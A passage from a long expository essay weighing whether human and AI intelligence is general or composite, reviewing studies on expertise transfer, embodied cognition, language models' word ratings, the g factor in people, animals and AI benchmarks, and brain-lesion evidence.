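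Radiologists, who search X-rays for tiny abnormalities, were no better than other people at finding the cartoon character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Among surgeons, previous experience with a virtual-reality simulator predicted performance on it, but years of practice and the number of keyhole operations did not. Another study that Kilov cites found that simulator scores were a poor guide to performance on patients. This weakens the evidence that surgical skill fails to transfer, because the simulator may be a poor imitation of surgery.

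Experience can also make people less flexible within their own field. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players found it harder to adapt. Expert accountants found it harder than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one. In another study, chess players solved four puzzles with the same idea and then received a fifth that had a better solution. Experts tended to repeat the familiar idea, while weaker players found the better one.

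Kilov concludes that expertise consists mostly of many narrow routines, and he extends this view to artificial general intelligence. He accepts that scientists sometimes apply one principle across very different fields, such as the inverse square law, which describes both gravity and electric forces. But he thinks experts usually look flexible because they have already met so many variations.

The studies support his claim that experts' advantages are narrow. They are less informative about mechanisms, because the Library Model also predicts that experts will lose their advantage when their specialised knowledge no longer applies. The radiologists' training gave them no advantage at finding Waldo, but they did no worse than anyone else, so they could still do a task they had not trained for.

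### Practice and far transfer

Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and their colleagues looked for far transfer in meta-analyses of studies that trained people in memory exercises, chess, music or video games. They concluded that people improve on the tasks they practise and on similar ones, but that there is little or no far transfer once the better-designed studies are given due weight. In those studies, the comparison group also does something engaging, so that both groups expect to improve.

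The absence of far transfer is strong evidence against the idea that mental exercise strengthens a general ability, but weaker evidence that no general ability exists. Practice may add knowledge and habits without changing the mechanism that uses them, just as reading more books does not improve eyesight. The finding therefore counts heavily against the general-purpose view only if its supporters expect practice to improve the general mechanism.

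### Learning from instruction and from school

People are far more flexible when somebody tells them what to do. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe a task in which monkeys and humans learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Which set applied depended on a context that the symbols did not directly reveal. Both species could learn to work out the context by trial and error, and their brains came to represent it in a similar way. But people given a verbal explanation could reach this state in minutes, while monkeys needed long training. In another study they mention, only the people who explicitly understood the task found the correct solution.

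The card experiments depend on the same ability. The students in Cosmides's experiment read a page about an invented culture, accepted that a man needed a tattoo to eat cassava, and applied the rule to four strangers. Evolution cannot have prepared them for that combination of tattoos and cassava. Even if a specialised program then detected cheats, something first had to turn the written story into a form the program could use.

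A supporter of the composite view can reply that language is itself a specialised program that passes information between other programs, as Carruthers proposed. The listener also needs to know the words already. But a system that can use language to set up almost any simple task does what a general mechanism should do under the general-purpose view.

Schooling provides evidence over a much longer period. Children who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing more and less educated people cannot show whether schooling raises scores. For a 2018 meta-analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob therefore used studies designed to separate the two effects, including studies of laws that kept pupils in school longer. They concluded that additional education raises scores on varied tests of mental ability.

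The apparent conflict with Sala and Gobet's results may arise because a school year is very different from a few weeks of memory exercises. Pupils practise reading, arithmetic, remembering facts and following unfamiliar instructions, and each of these may help with several tests. Their scores could therefore rise on all the tests because they have learned many separate skills, or because school has improved something that every test requires. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether pupils gain as much on tests unlike anything they did in class.

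## Experiments on how far thought depends on the body

According to the theory of grounded cognition, a student who solves a puzzle about cassava and tattoos understands the story using her brain's systems for taste, touch and movement, even though she isn't tasting cassava or feeling a needle. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* places this theory within the wider field of embodied cognition. In the main rival theory, concepts are abstract symbols, independent of any particular sense.

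The theory makes testable predictions. If people understand a sentence about handing over a pen by simulating the movement, which means partly running the brain's program for making it, then the sentence should affect a real arm movement made at the same time. People should find it harder to recognise actions they have never been able to perform, and people who have never seen colours should know less about them. A system that learns only from text should do worst on those features of things that people learn through sensing and moving.

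### Sentences and arm movements

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some sentences, such as "Art handed you the pen", described movement towards the reader, and others described movement away. Participants answered yes by moving a hand from a central button to one nearer to or farther from their body. They responded faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. In one experiment with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of the average response time. The finding became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for embodied cognition.

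Glenberg and Kaschak later joined an eighteen-laboratory attempt to repeat the finding. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. The team published its methods and criteria in advance. It would treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible, and only one above 100 milliseconds as consistent with the earlier research. After the team excluded left-handers and people who made too many errors, 1,278 participants remained.

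None of the laboratories found a reliable effect. In the 12 that tested native English speakers, people took about 1,935 milliseconds on average to start moving, whether or not the directions matched. The team estimated that any true effect in this group was no larger than about half a percent of the response time.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* raises two objections. The first is that the procedure was complicated, because participants had to decide on every trial whether to respond at all, and the direction of the response could change each time. The second is that averaging could have hidden two real effects, because participants in almost every English-speaking laboratory formed two clusters, one faster when the directions matched and the other slower. But the theory predicts only faster responses when the directions match, and differences between the sentences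 might explain both clusters. Participants heard the sentences in different pairings with the movements, so a sentence that took longer to understand could have raised the effect for some people and lowered it for others. Morey and colleagues found signs that differences between sentences contribute to the effect's unreliability.

Even a reliable effect would have been hard to interpret. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that people may react to the last words they read, such as "to you", without simulating what the whole sentence describes.

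Morey and colleagues warn against rejecting embodied cognition because of one failed replication. They tested only one version of the task, and brain imaging has shown activity in movement areas while people process language. However, this activity might result from understanding rather than contribute to it, just as the word "hammer" may come to mind after we have recognised a hammer.

### Recognising actions without having performed them

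The same question arises when people watch others act. After discovering mirror neurons in monkeys, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues proposed that we understand an action immediately because our brains translate what we see into the commands for doing it ourselves. If so, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what other people do with theirs.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compared eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms with 27 people with typical limbs. Both groups first watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Each clip initially lasted a third of a second and got longer in steps, with up to 14 versions. The eight people recognised the actions after a median of 4.3 steps, and the others after 4.7, so a lack of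 experience with the movements did not slow them down.

In another experiment, participants saw only 12 moving dots, which marked the main joints of an actor's body. The table shows the median number of actions they recognised. It leaves out one of the eight, who was also born without legs and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action.

| Group | Arm actions (out of 20) | Leg actions (out of 20) |
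|---|---|---|
| Seven people born with missing or shortened arms | 10 | 18 |
| Comparison group | 14 | 17 |

When an actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, both groups recognised nearly all of them, so the people with missing or shortened arms had difficulty only when the picture was very poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza propose that we normally recognise an action by comparing what we see with a stored description of how it looks, and that when this fails, silently imitating the movement may help us hold it in mind long enough to work it out. They had earlier concluded that vision was enough even with the dots, after testing the first five of these people, two of whom did slightly better on arm actions than on leg actions relative to the comparison group.

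The sample was only eight people, of whom four had no hands at all and one had working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders. People born without arms may develop unusually good visual skills to compensate, in which case other people might still depend on simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza consider this less likely, partly because a patient known as J.R. continued to recognise actions as quickly and accurately as other people during three years in which a disease progressively damaged the parts of his brain that control movement.

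A related experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake a pattern in response times for evidence of simulation. People take longer to decide whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand when the hand is in a position that would be awkward to adopt. Many psychologists inferred that people imagine moving their own hand into place. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without upper limbs who was as fast and accurate as other people. He was also slower with the awkward positions, although he had never had hands and so could not have been using commands for moving them.

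These findings are evidence against the idea that we can understand an action only through the habit of performing it, but not against specialised programs in general, since a store of descriptions of human movements would itself be specialised.

### Colour in people born blind

People who are blind from birth can learn about colour only indirectly, and mostly through language. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can reason about causes and effects involving colour. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age tend to judge red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

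Blind people's knowledge of how things look has limits, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted people judged bears larger than cows. Someone can therefore learn a fact about how things look without using it as sighted people do.

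Brain imaging results are also mixed. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared blind and sighted people's brain responses to animal names and to words for light, such as "sparkle" and "flash". The two groups' responses were broadly similar, and early visual areas were no more active than at rest, even in sighted people. Colour words may be an exception, because some earlier studies found that they engage visual areas in sighted but not blind people.

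This research shows that language can convey a good deal about a sense someone lacks. But blind people can still touch, hear, smell and move around, so the research cannot show what language would convey to someone with no senses.

### Word ratings by people and language models

A language model trained only on text comes closer to that extreme. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven scales covered general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Another five covered how much people experience something through actions of the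 foot, hand, mouth, head or torso.

The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the human participants, but changed the questions about the senses and movement because a model kept replying that it had no body. For example, they asked how much human beings experience a flower through smell, rather than how much the model did.

People don't fully agree with each other about such ratings either, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with individual people with how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no reliable sign that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other.

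| Model | Trained with images? | General features (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad things are had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human ratings, while its ratings of how much they involve the hand and arm had a correlation of 0.66. Xu and colleagues also examined which words the models treated as similar ("pasta" is more like "noodles" than "roses", for example). The GPT models were least like people when the comparison used movement, while the two Google models were about equally unlike people on movement and on the senses.

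Training with images seems to have helped. A preliminary version of *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation for visual experience of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The later version shows that GPT-4's advantage was generally larger on scales, including touch, that people's own ratings link to vision. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that its developer has not disclosed. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which makes it harder to attribute GPT-4's advantage to images.

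The poor match on movement could mean that people learn these features by moving, or that they seldom write about them, since few descriptions of a flower mention the torso. The models' successes are also limited evidence about people, because GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-3.5, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, according to an estimate that Xu and colleagues cite.

### Newer models and further training

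*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, by asking them to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better, but were still weak on sensory features.

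The models did much worse when they had to produce their own descriptions. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The models listed more words merely associated with the noun, and fewer emotions and inner states, than people did. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared how often models and people used each category for each noun. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better.

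The models could therefore judge whether a word involves emotion when asked, but unlike people, they rarely mentioned emotion unprompted. Similarly, the blind participants knew the colours of fruit but did not sort by them. The difference between the models and people may not result from the models' lack of a body, though. Developers train models to give informative answers, which could discourage the models from listing feelings. The human answers also came from German speakers, while the models worked with English translations. However, a second experiment with different words and participants found a similar gap.

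A language model can learn to rate words more as humans do without having a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of how English words relate to the senses and movement. On other English words, the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the match on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. However, training on questions and answers about the senses did little to improve the model's ratings, so the model trained on ratings may partly have learned how to do the rating task.

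The extra training gave the model no new experience of touch or movement, but it did give it information from people who have that experience. A poor rating may therefore reflect gaps in ordinary text rather than a limit on what a system without a body can learn. For the same reason, a good rating does not show that a model understands a flower as a person does.

### Weak and strong claims about the body

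The weak embodied claim is that the body and senses shape some concepts and help with some tasks. Two findings support it: people born without arms had difficulty with the moving dots, and blind and sighted people use colour differently. These effects are fairly specific, and much of what people know about actions and appearances seems not to depend on having the relevant limb or sense.

The strong claim is that thought is impossible without a body. The experiments undermine one argument for it, that we must simulate an action to recognise it. They cannot test the claim itself, because even a person without arms or sight has a body and a lifetime of experience with it. Language models do not provide a neutral test either. Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that if understanding language requires bodily simulation, we can deny, without running any experiment,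 that text-only models understand it.

The experiments bear less directly on enactivism, which ties cognition to self-maintenance rather than to any particular limb or sense. A blind person and a person born without arms both keep themselves alive and have needs of their own, so an enactivist has no reason to expect either to be less of an agent. Adding images to a model's training may improve its ratings, but the model still has no need to maintain itself. To test enactivism, researchers would have to vary whether a system's survival depends on what it does and see whether that changes how it thinks.

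## What correlations between test scores show

Intelligence researchers study how people differ. People who do better than average on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better on very different ones, such as imagining how an object would look rotated. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call this perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. It looks like good evidence for the general-purpose view, since a mechanism that worked on every subject could make a person good at all of them.

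### How psychologists extract *g*

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between schoolchildren's results on six measures. The table shows four of them.

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | |
| English | 0.78 | – | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |
| Loading on *g* | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

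Every correlation is positive. Factor analysis gives each subject a number, called its loading, so that the product of any two subjects' loadings is roughly the correlation between them. The loadings for English and music are 0.80 and 0.65. Their product is 0.52, and the actual correlation is 0.51. The factor behind these loadings is *g*. Spearman thought it measured a mental energy that people use in all intellectual work.

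One factor is not quite enough to describe most sets of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation. Later models therefore put broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between *g* and the individual tests. Hendrycks and colleagues based their scoring of AI systems on one such model. *g* usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores.

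Kovacs and Conway point out that *g* is a mathematical consequence of positive correlations. Whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, factor analysis can produce a general factor that correlates positively with each of them. Extracting *g* therefore summarises the correlations without explaining them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to interpret such a factor. It could be a common cause, as temperature is when several thermometers give similar readings, or only a summary, like an economic index that combines many figures but does not cause companies to succeed.

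### Thomson's overlapping abilities

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could appear without any general ability. Suppose that the mind contains a large number N of small abilities, which vary independently and equally between people. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities selected. If one test uses a share p of the abilities and another uses a share q, they will have about pqN abilities in common. Their expected correlation is

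pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

With 1,000 abilities, two tests that each use half of them will share about 250, so their correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. A test that uses 80% of the abilities and one that uses 20% will correlate at 0.4.

The correlation √(pq) equals √p multiplied by √q, with one number for each test. A single general factor would produce exactly this pattern, so factor analysis would find a *g* on which the two tests had loadings of √p and √q. Kovacs and Conway cite a proof that no statistical method can distinguish models like Thomson's from models with a single general factor.

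However, Thomson's abilities differ somewhat from the specialised programs of the composite view, because any of them might contribute to a vocabulary test or a geometry test. His model has no single cause, but it still includes mechanisms that serve many subjects.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should draw on few abilities. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly. Brain damage can impair one ability alone, whereas the impairment should spread if abilities overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are reliable.

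### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another develop. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, for instance, and better strategies help the child to use memory more efficiently. They called this mutualism and borrowed its equation from ecology:

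dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

- x_i is the current level of one ability, and dx_i/dt is its rate of growth.
- a_i determines how quickly the ability grows.
- K_i is the level that the ability would reach without help. As x_i approaches K_i, the first term falls to zero.
- M_ij is the amount by which ability j helps ability i. The sum, Σ, runs over all the other abilities, so the second term adds more growth when the abilities that help are well developed.

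Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j, which is the ability's own limit plus the help it receives.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and set the limit on each ability's growth independently. When the abilities did not help each other grow, their final levels were uncorrelated. When every ability helped every other equally (every M_ij was 0.05), the correlations were around 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The results looked much the same when the researchers removed this help and made the limits correlated instead, as a real general cause would.

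In this simulation, help from other abilities raises an ability with an average limit of 3 to about 12, because each of the other fifteen contributes 0.05 × 12, or 0.6. Two people can have the same high *g* for different reasons. One may have high limits for memory and the other for language, and in each case the strong abilities raise the rest.

Mutualism seems to conflict with the finding that practice produces little or no far transfer. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that the links between abilities can be weak and few, and some can be negative. Their equation implies that raising the limit of one ability in their simulation would eventually raise each of the others by about a sixth as much as it raised that ability. A study of a few weeks' training could easily miss an effect of that size, especially if the effect took years to build up.

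Some direct evidence suggests that abilities affect each other's growth. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more on a test of reasoning about patterns, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same relationship in 227 children aged six to eight. Neither study changed one ability to see whether the other changed too, so an unmeasured factor, such as the quality of schooling, could have contributed to both.

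### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway revised Thomson's idea by drawing on research into working memory. In their theory, a test requires some processes that are specific to its subject, such as words or shapes, and some executive processes that work on any subject, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Scores on all kinds of test correlate because every test requires executive processes, and the correlations are stronger between tests on the same subject because they also share specific processes.

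Their evidence includes a comparison of memory tests. In a simple test, people repeat a list of words or digits. In a complex one, they read sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each, so they have to control their attention as well as store words. Whether the material is verbal or spatial affects results less on complex tests than on simple ones. In one study, about two thirds of what the complex tests had in common extended across both kinds of material.

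*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, in process-overlap theory, strength in one verbal process can compensate for weakness in another, but one executive process cannot compensate for another. Someone who keeps losing track of the instructions will do badly on both verbal and spatial puzzles. This would help explain why *g* accounts for more of the differences among people with low scores than among people with high scores. Weak executive processes limit performance on every test, while people without that weakness differ mainly in their specific abilities.

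Kovacs and Conway reject a single general ability, but the executive processes they propose still work on any subject. Their theory therefore supports a mixture of the general-purpose and composite views. At least one defender of *g* has welcomed it, in a reply titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

### Evidence for and against a single cause

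Very different theories can predict the same correlations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them. Kovacs and Conway imagine a man who excels at both vocabulary and mental rotation. If he used one general ability for both, brain damage could not impair one and spare the other. But some patients have lost verbal abilities and kept spatial ones, and others the reverse.

Changes in scores over time are also hard to explain with a single ability. Average scores on pattern-reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. An increase in one general ability should have raised all these scores more evenly.

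Defenders of *g* reply that brain damage and historical change affect more specific abilities but not *g*. Jensen thought that *g* reflected a property shared by all mental processes, such as their speed, and was not itself an ability or a process. If one person's nerve cells worked faster than another's, all of the first person's specialised programs might work better, and an injury could still destroy just one of them. *g* would then have a real cause even if the mind were entirely composite.

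Researchers have not found a property that explains most of *g*. One promising candidate, the condition of the fibres that connect parts of the brain, explains only about 10% of the differences in *g* between people. Some researchers have identified *g* with a particular brain network.

Defenders can also point out that *g* predicts how well people do at school and at work, and that different sets of tests yield nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95. These findings show that *g* is more than an accident of which tests psychologists chose. But Thomson's model also predicts that different sets of tests will yield nearly the same *g*, because two large sets would each draw on most of the same small abilities.

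Even if *g* had a single cause, that cause would only explain differences between people. Kovacs and Conway observe that the last survivor of a meteor collision would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody to compare with. If everyone had an equally good general-purpose reasoning mechanism, it would produce no differences in test scores, so it would contribute nothing to *g*. We therefore can't infer from the size of *g* how much of a person's competence comes from general mechanisms.

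### A common factor in other animals

*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, recent animal studies have found that such a factor explains 30% to 60% of the variation in performance.

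The lower figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the main component of four tests must account for at least a quarter of the variation even if the tests are completely unrelated, and in a small sample chance will push it higher. The animals tested may also be unrepresentative. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* notes that mouse studies typically use males raised in standard laboratory conditions, and that researchers who test wild birds may mostly catch the bolder ones.

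Different tasks may also test the same ability. If an animal has to learn which colour signals food in one task and which location does in another, its scores on both may depend on how well it learns associations. Critics argue that this could produce a common factor without any broader intelligence. But a learning process that works equally well for colours and locations is itself fairly general, even if much simpler than human reasoning.

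### A common factor in AI models

AI researchers have applied factor analysis to language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of problems) in place of mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They concluded that the benchmarks measured achievement rather than intelligence.

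These studies differed in the number of factors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that Burnell and colleagues used three, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Its own analysis supported one general factor, with additional links between some benchmarks with similar content.

Newer studies have also found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. This is evidence against the assumption that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) attributes that assumption to many leaderboards.

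In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks. But newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes the benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's average improvement over time, the component still accounted for 77%.

Subtracting the effect of release dates does not remove the effect of scale, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training. Suppose a model consisted entirely of separate circuits for law, chess and programming. If its developer made it larger and trained it on more text about all three subjects, every circuit could improve. Test scores from small and large versions would then show a strong common factor, even though no circuit served more than one subject.

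Shared training data can have a similar effect. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that learns more from this text may improve on many benchmarks at once. Krakauer adds that developers optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, which could raise several scores together.

Krakauer also removed the common factor to look for specialisation beneath it. Scores in advanced mathematics and science still rose and fell together, as did scores in school arithmetic and programming. Most of the other correlations became negative, and the average over all pairs was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as a sign of trade-offs between abilities, but they are largely a result of the method. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, as they did here, removing it leaves correlations that average about −0.25 even if there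 are no trade-offs.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is also tentative. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. The later group contained just four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Scores close to the maximum also leave little variation to analyse.

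The common factor is larger in AI models than in people, but this does not mean that the models are more general, because its size depends on the sample. If psychologists tested five-year-olds and adults together, the correlations would be stronger than among adults alone, because the adults would do better than the children on almost every test.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* notes that *g* describes a population, not how general any one agent is. If a developer tested a million copies of the same model, their scores would differ only by chance. There would be no common factor, even though each copy would have all the original's abilities. To find out whether those abilities depend on the same parts, researchers have to look inside the model, or disable some of its parts and see which abilities it loses.

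## Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists test whether two human abilities depend on the same parts of the brain by scanning healthy people to see which regions become active during different tasks, and by testing patients to see which abilities an injury has removed. If humans are composites of specialised programs, most regions should respond to one kind of problem, whereas the same regions should be active whatever the subject if humans are general-purpose agents. The brain contains some regions that specialise in this way and others that are active across subjects.

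### Regions for faces, language and other minds

In people and monkeys, patches of visual cortex in the temporal lobe respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects, while other patches respond most strongly to bodies, hands or scenes. A brain injury can leave someone unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise most other things.

Researchers locate the language network by scanning people's brains and finding the regions that respond more to written sentences than to meaningless strings of letters. According to *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, these regions also respond to speech and sign language, and when people produce language or talk to themselves silently. The paper also reports that they do not take part in sorting objects into categories, even though people have words for most of the categories they use.

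The evidence about understanding other minds includes patient R.M., who had trouble with other people's thoughts as well as with exchanges. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* compares patients with the disease to healthy people on several tests of mental control and on the Faux Pas test, in which people judge whether a character in a story has said something tactless by mistake. When the researchers allowed for differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, the differences on the tests of mental control were no longer statistically significant, but the difference on the Faux Pas test remained. Understanding other people therefore seems to need something besides fluid intelligence. Whatever else it needs may not be specific to other minds, however, because the same team found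 a similar pattern for multitasking in earlier studies of other patients.

### The multiple-demand network

Some brain regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, become more active when many different kinds of task get harder. John Duncan named them the "multiple-demand network". *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* reports that activity increased in almost identical places whether a visual task or a listening task was made harder. In *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, 15 people held more or fewer items in memory. A frontoparietal network responded to the extra load whether the items were faces, letters, words or scenes.

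General and specialised regions can be very close together. In 1861 Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the area named after him is specialised for language. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, concluded that both sides were right, because the area contains a part that responds quite specifically to language, surrounded by a part that responds to a broad range of tasks. They found this by analysing each person's scans separately. The exact position of these regions varies from person to person, so averaging many people's scans can blend a specialised region with its general neighbour.

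*Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual* reports a similar result in nine people. One prefrontal region responded strongly to a heavier memory load with all four kinds of material, while two nearby regions, one of them part of the language network, did not respond reliably to the heavier load with any material.

The brain areas active during different intelligence tests also overlap a great deal. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* covers 60 adults who did 12 such tests. The researchers measured the overlap between two tests as twice the volume of brain active in both, divided by the sum of the volumes active in each. The average was 0.8, the same as if each test activated 100 cubic centimetres and 80 of them were shared. But the researchers compared each test with rest, so some of this overlap could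 come from looking at a screen and responding, which all the tests required.

Scans have two further limits as evidence of general mechanisms. A region can be active during a task without being needed for it. It can also look general because it contains several groups of specialised nerve cells, a possibility that *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* describes. Each point in a scan combines the activity of many cells, so if one group handled words and another handled faces, the region would appear to respond to both.

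### Damage to the two systems

Injuries provide better evidence about which regions people need. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) studied 80 patients with lasting damage to a limited part of the brain. They estimated how much of each lesion fell within each network using scans of healthy volunteers, 63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network. They weighted each damaged point by the share of volunteers who had shown activity there. For example, 10 cubic centimetres of damage in a region where 30% of volunteers had shown language activity counted as 3 cubic centimetres of damage to the language network.

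The patients took a test of fluid intelligence made up of puzzles with shapes and letters. Woolgar and colleagues had no scores from before the injuries, so they estimated them from each patient's age and score on a reading test, which depends on long-established knowledge. The difference between the estimated and actual scores showed how much fluid intelligence a patient had lost. For comparison, they used a test of verbal fluency, in which people say as many words as they can that begin with a given letter, and removed the part of the result that fluid intelligence could predict.

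The table shows how closely the amount of damage was related to performance. A negative correlation means that patients with more damage did worse.

| Measure | Multiple-demand damage | Language-network damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, all 80 patients | −0.304 | 0.043 |
| Fluid intelligence, 44 patients with frontal damage | −0.258 | −0.087 |
| Verbal fluency, 79 patients | 0.171 | −0.275 |

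Each kind of damage therefore predicted a loss in one ability but not the other. This is hard to explain if both abilities depend on a single general mechanism, or if larger injuries make people worse at everything. It also counts against Carruthers's proposal that the language faculty lets people combine ideas from different subjects. If that were so, we would expect damage to the language network to make people worse at solving new problems.

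The correlations are modest, however. Damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence the patients had lost. The study also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, although these patients would provide the most severe test of Carruthers's idea. Woolgar and colleagues cite other research in which people with severe aphasia could still think in complex ways. They accept that language may help some of these abilities develop in childhood.

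A larger study did not confirm the role of the multiple-demand network. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues gave 227 patients with brain damage and 165 healthy people 12 pattern-completion puzzles. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7, and those with right frontal damage 6.5. Patients with damage to part of the multiple-demand network did not do significantly worse than the other patients, and how much of the network was damaged did not predict their scores.

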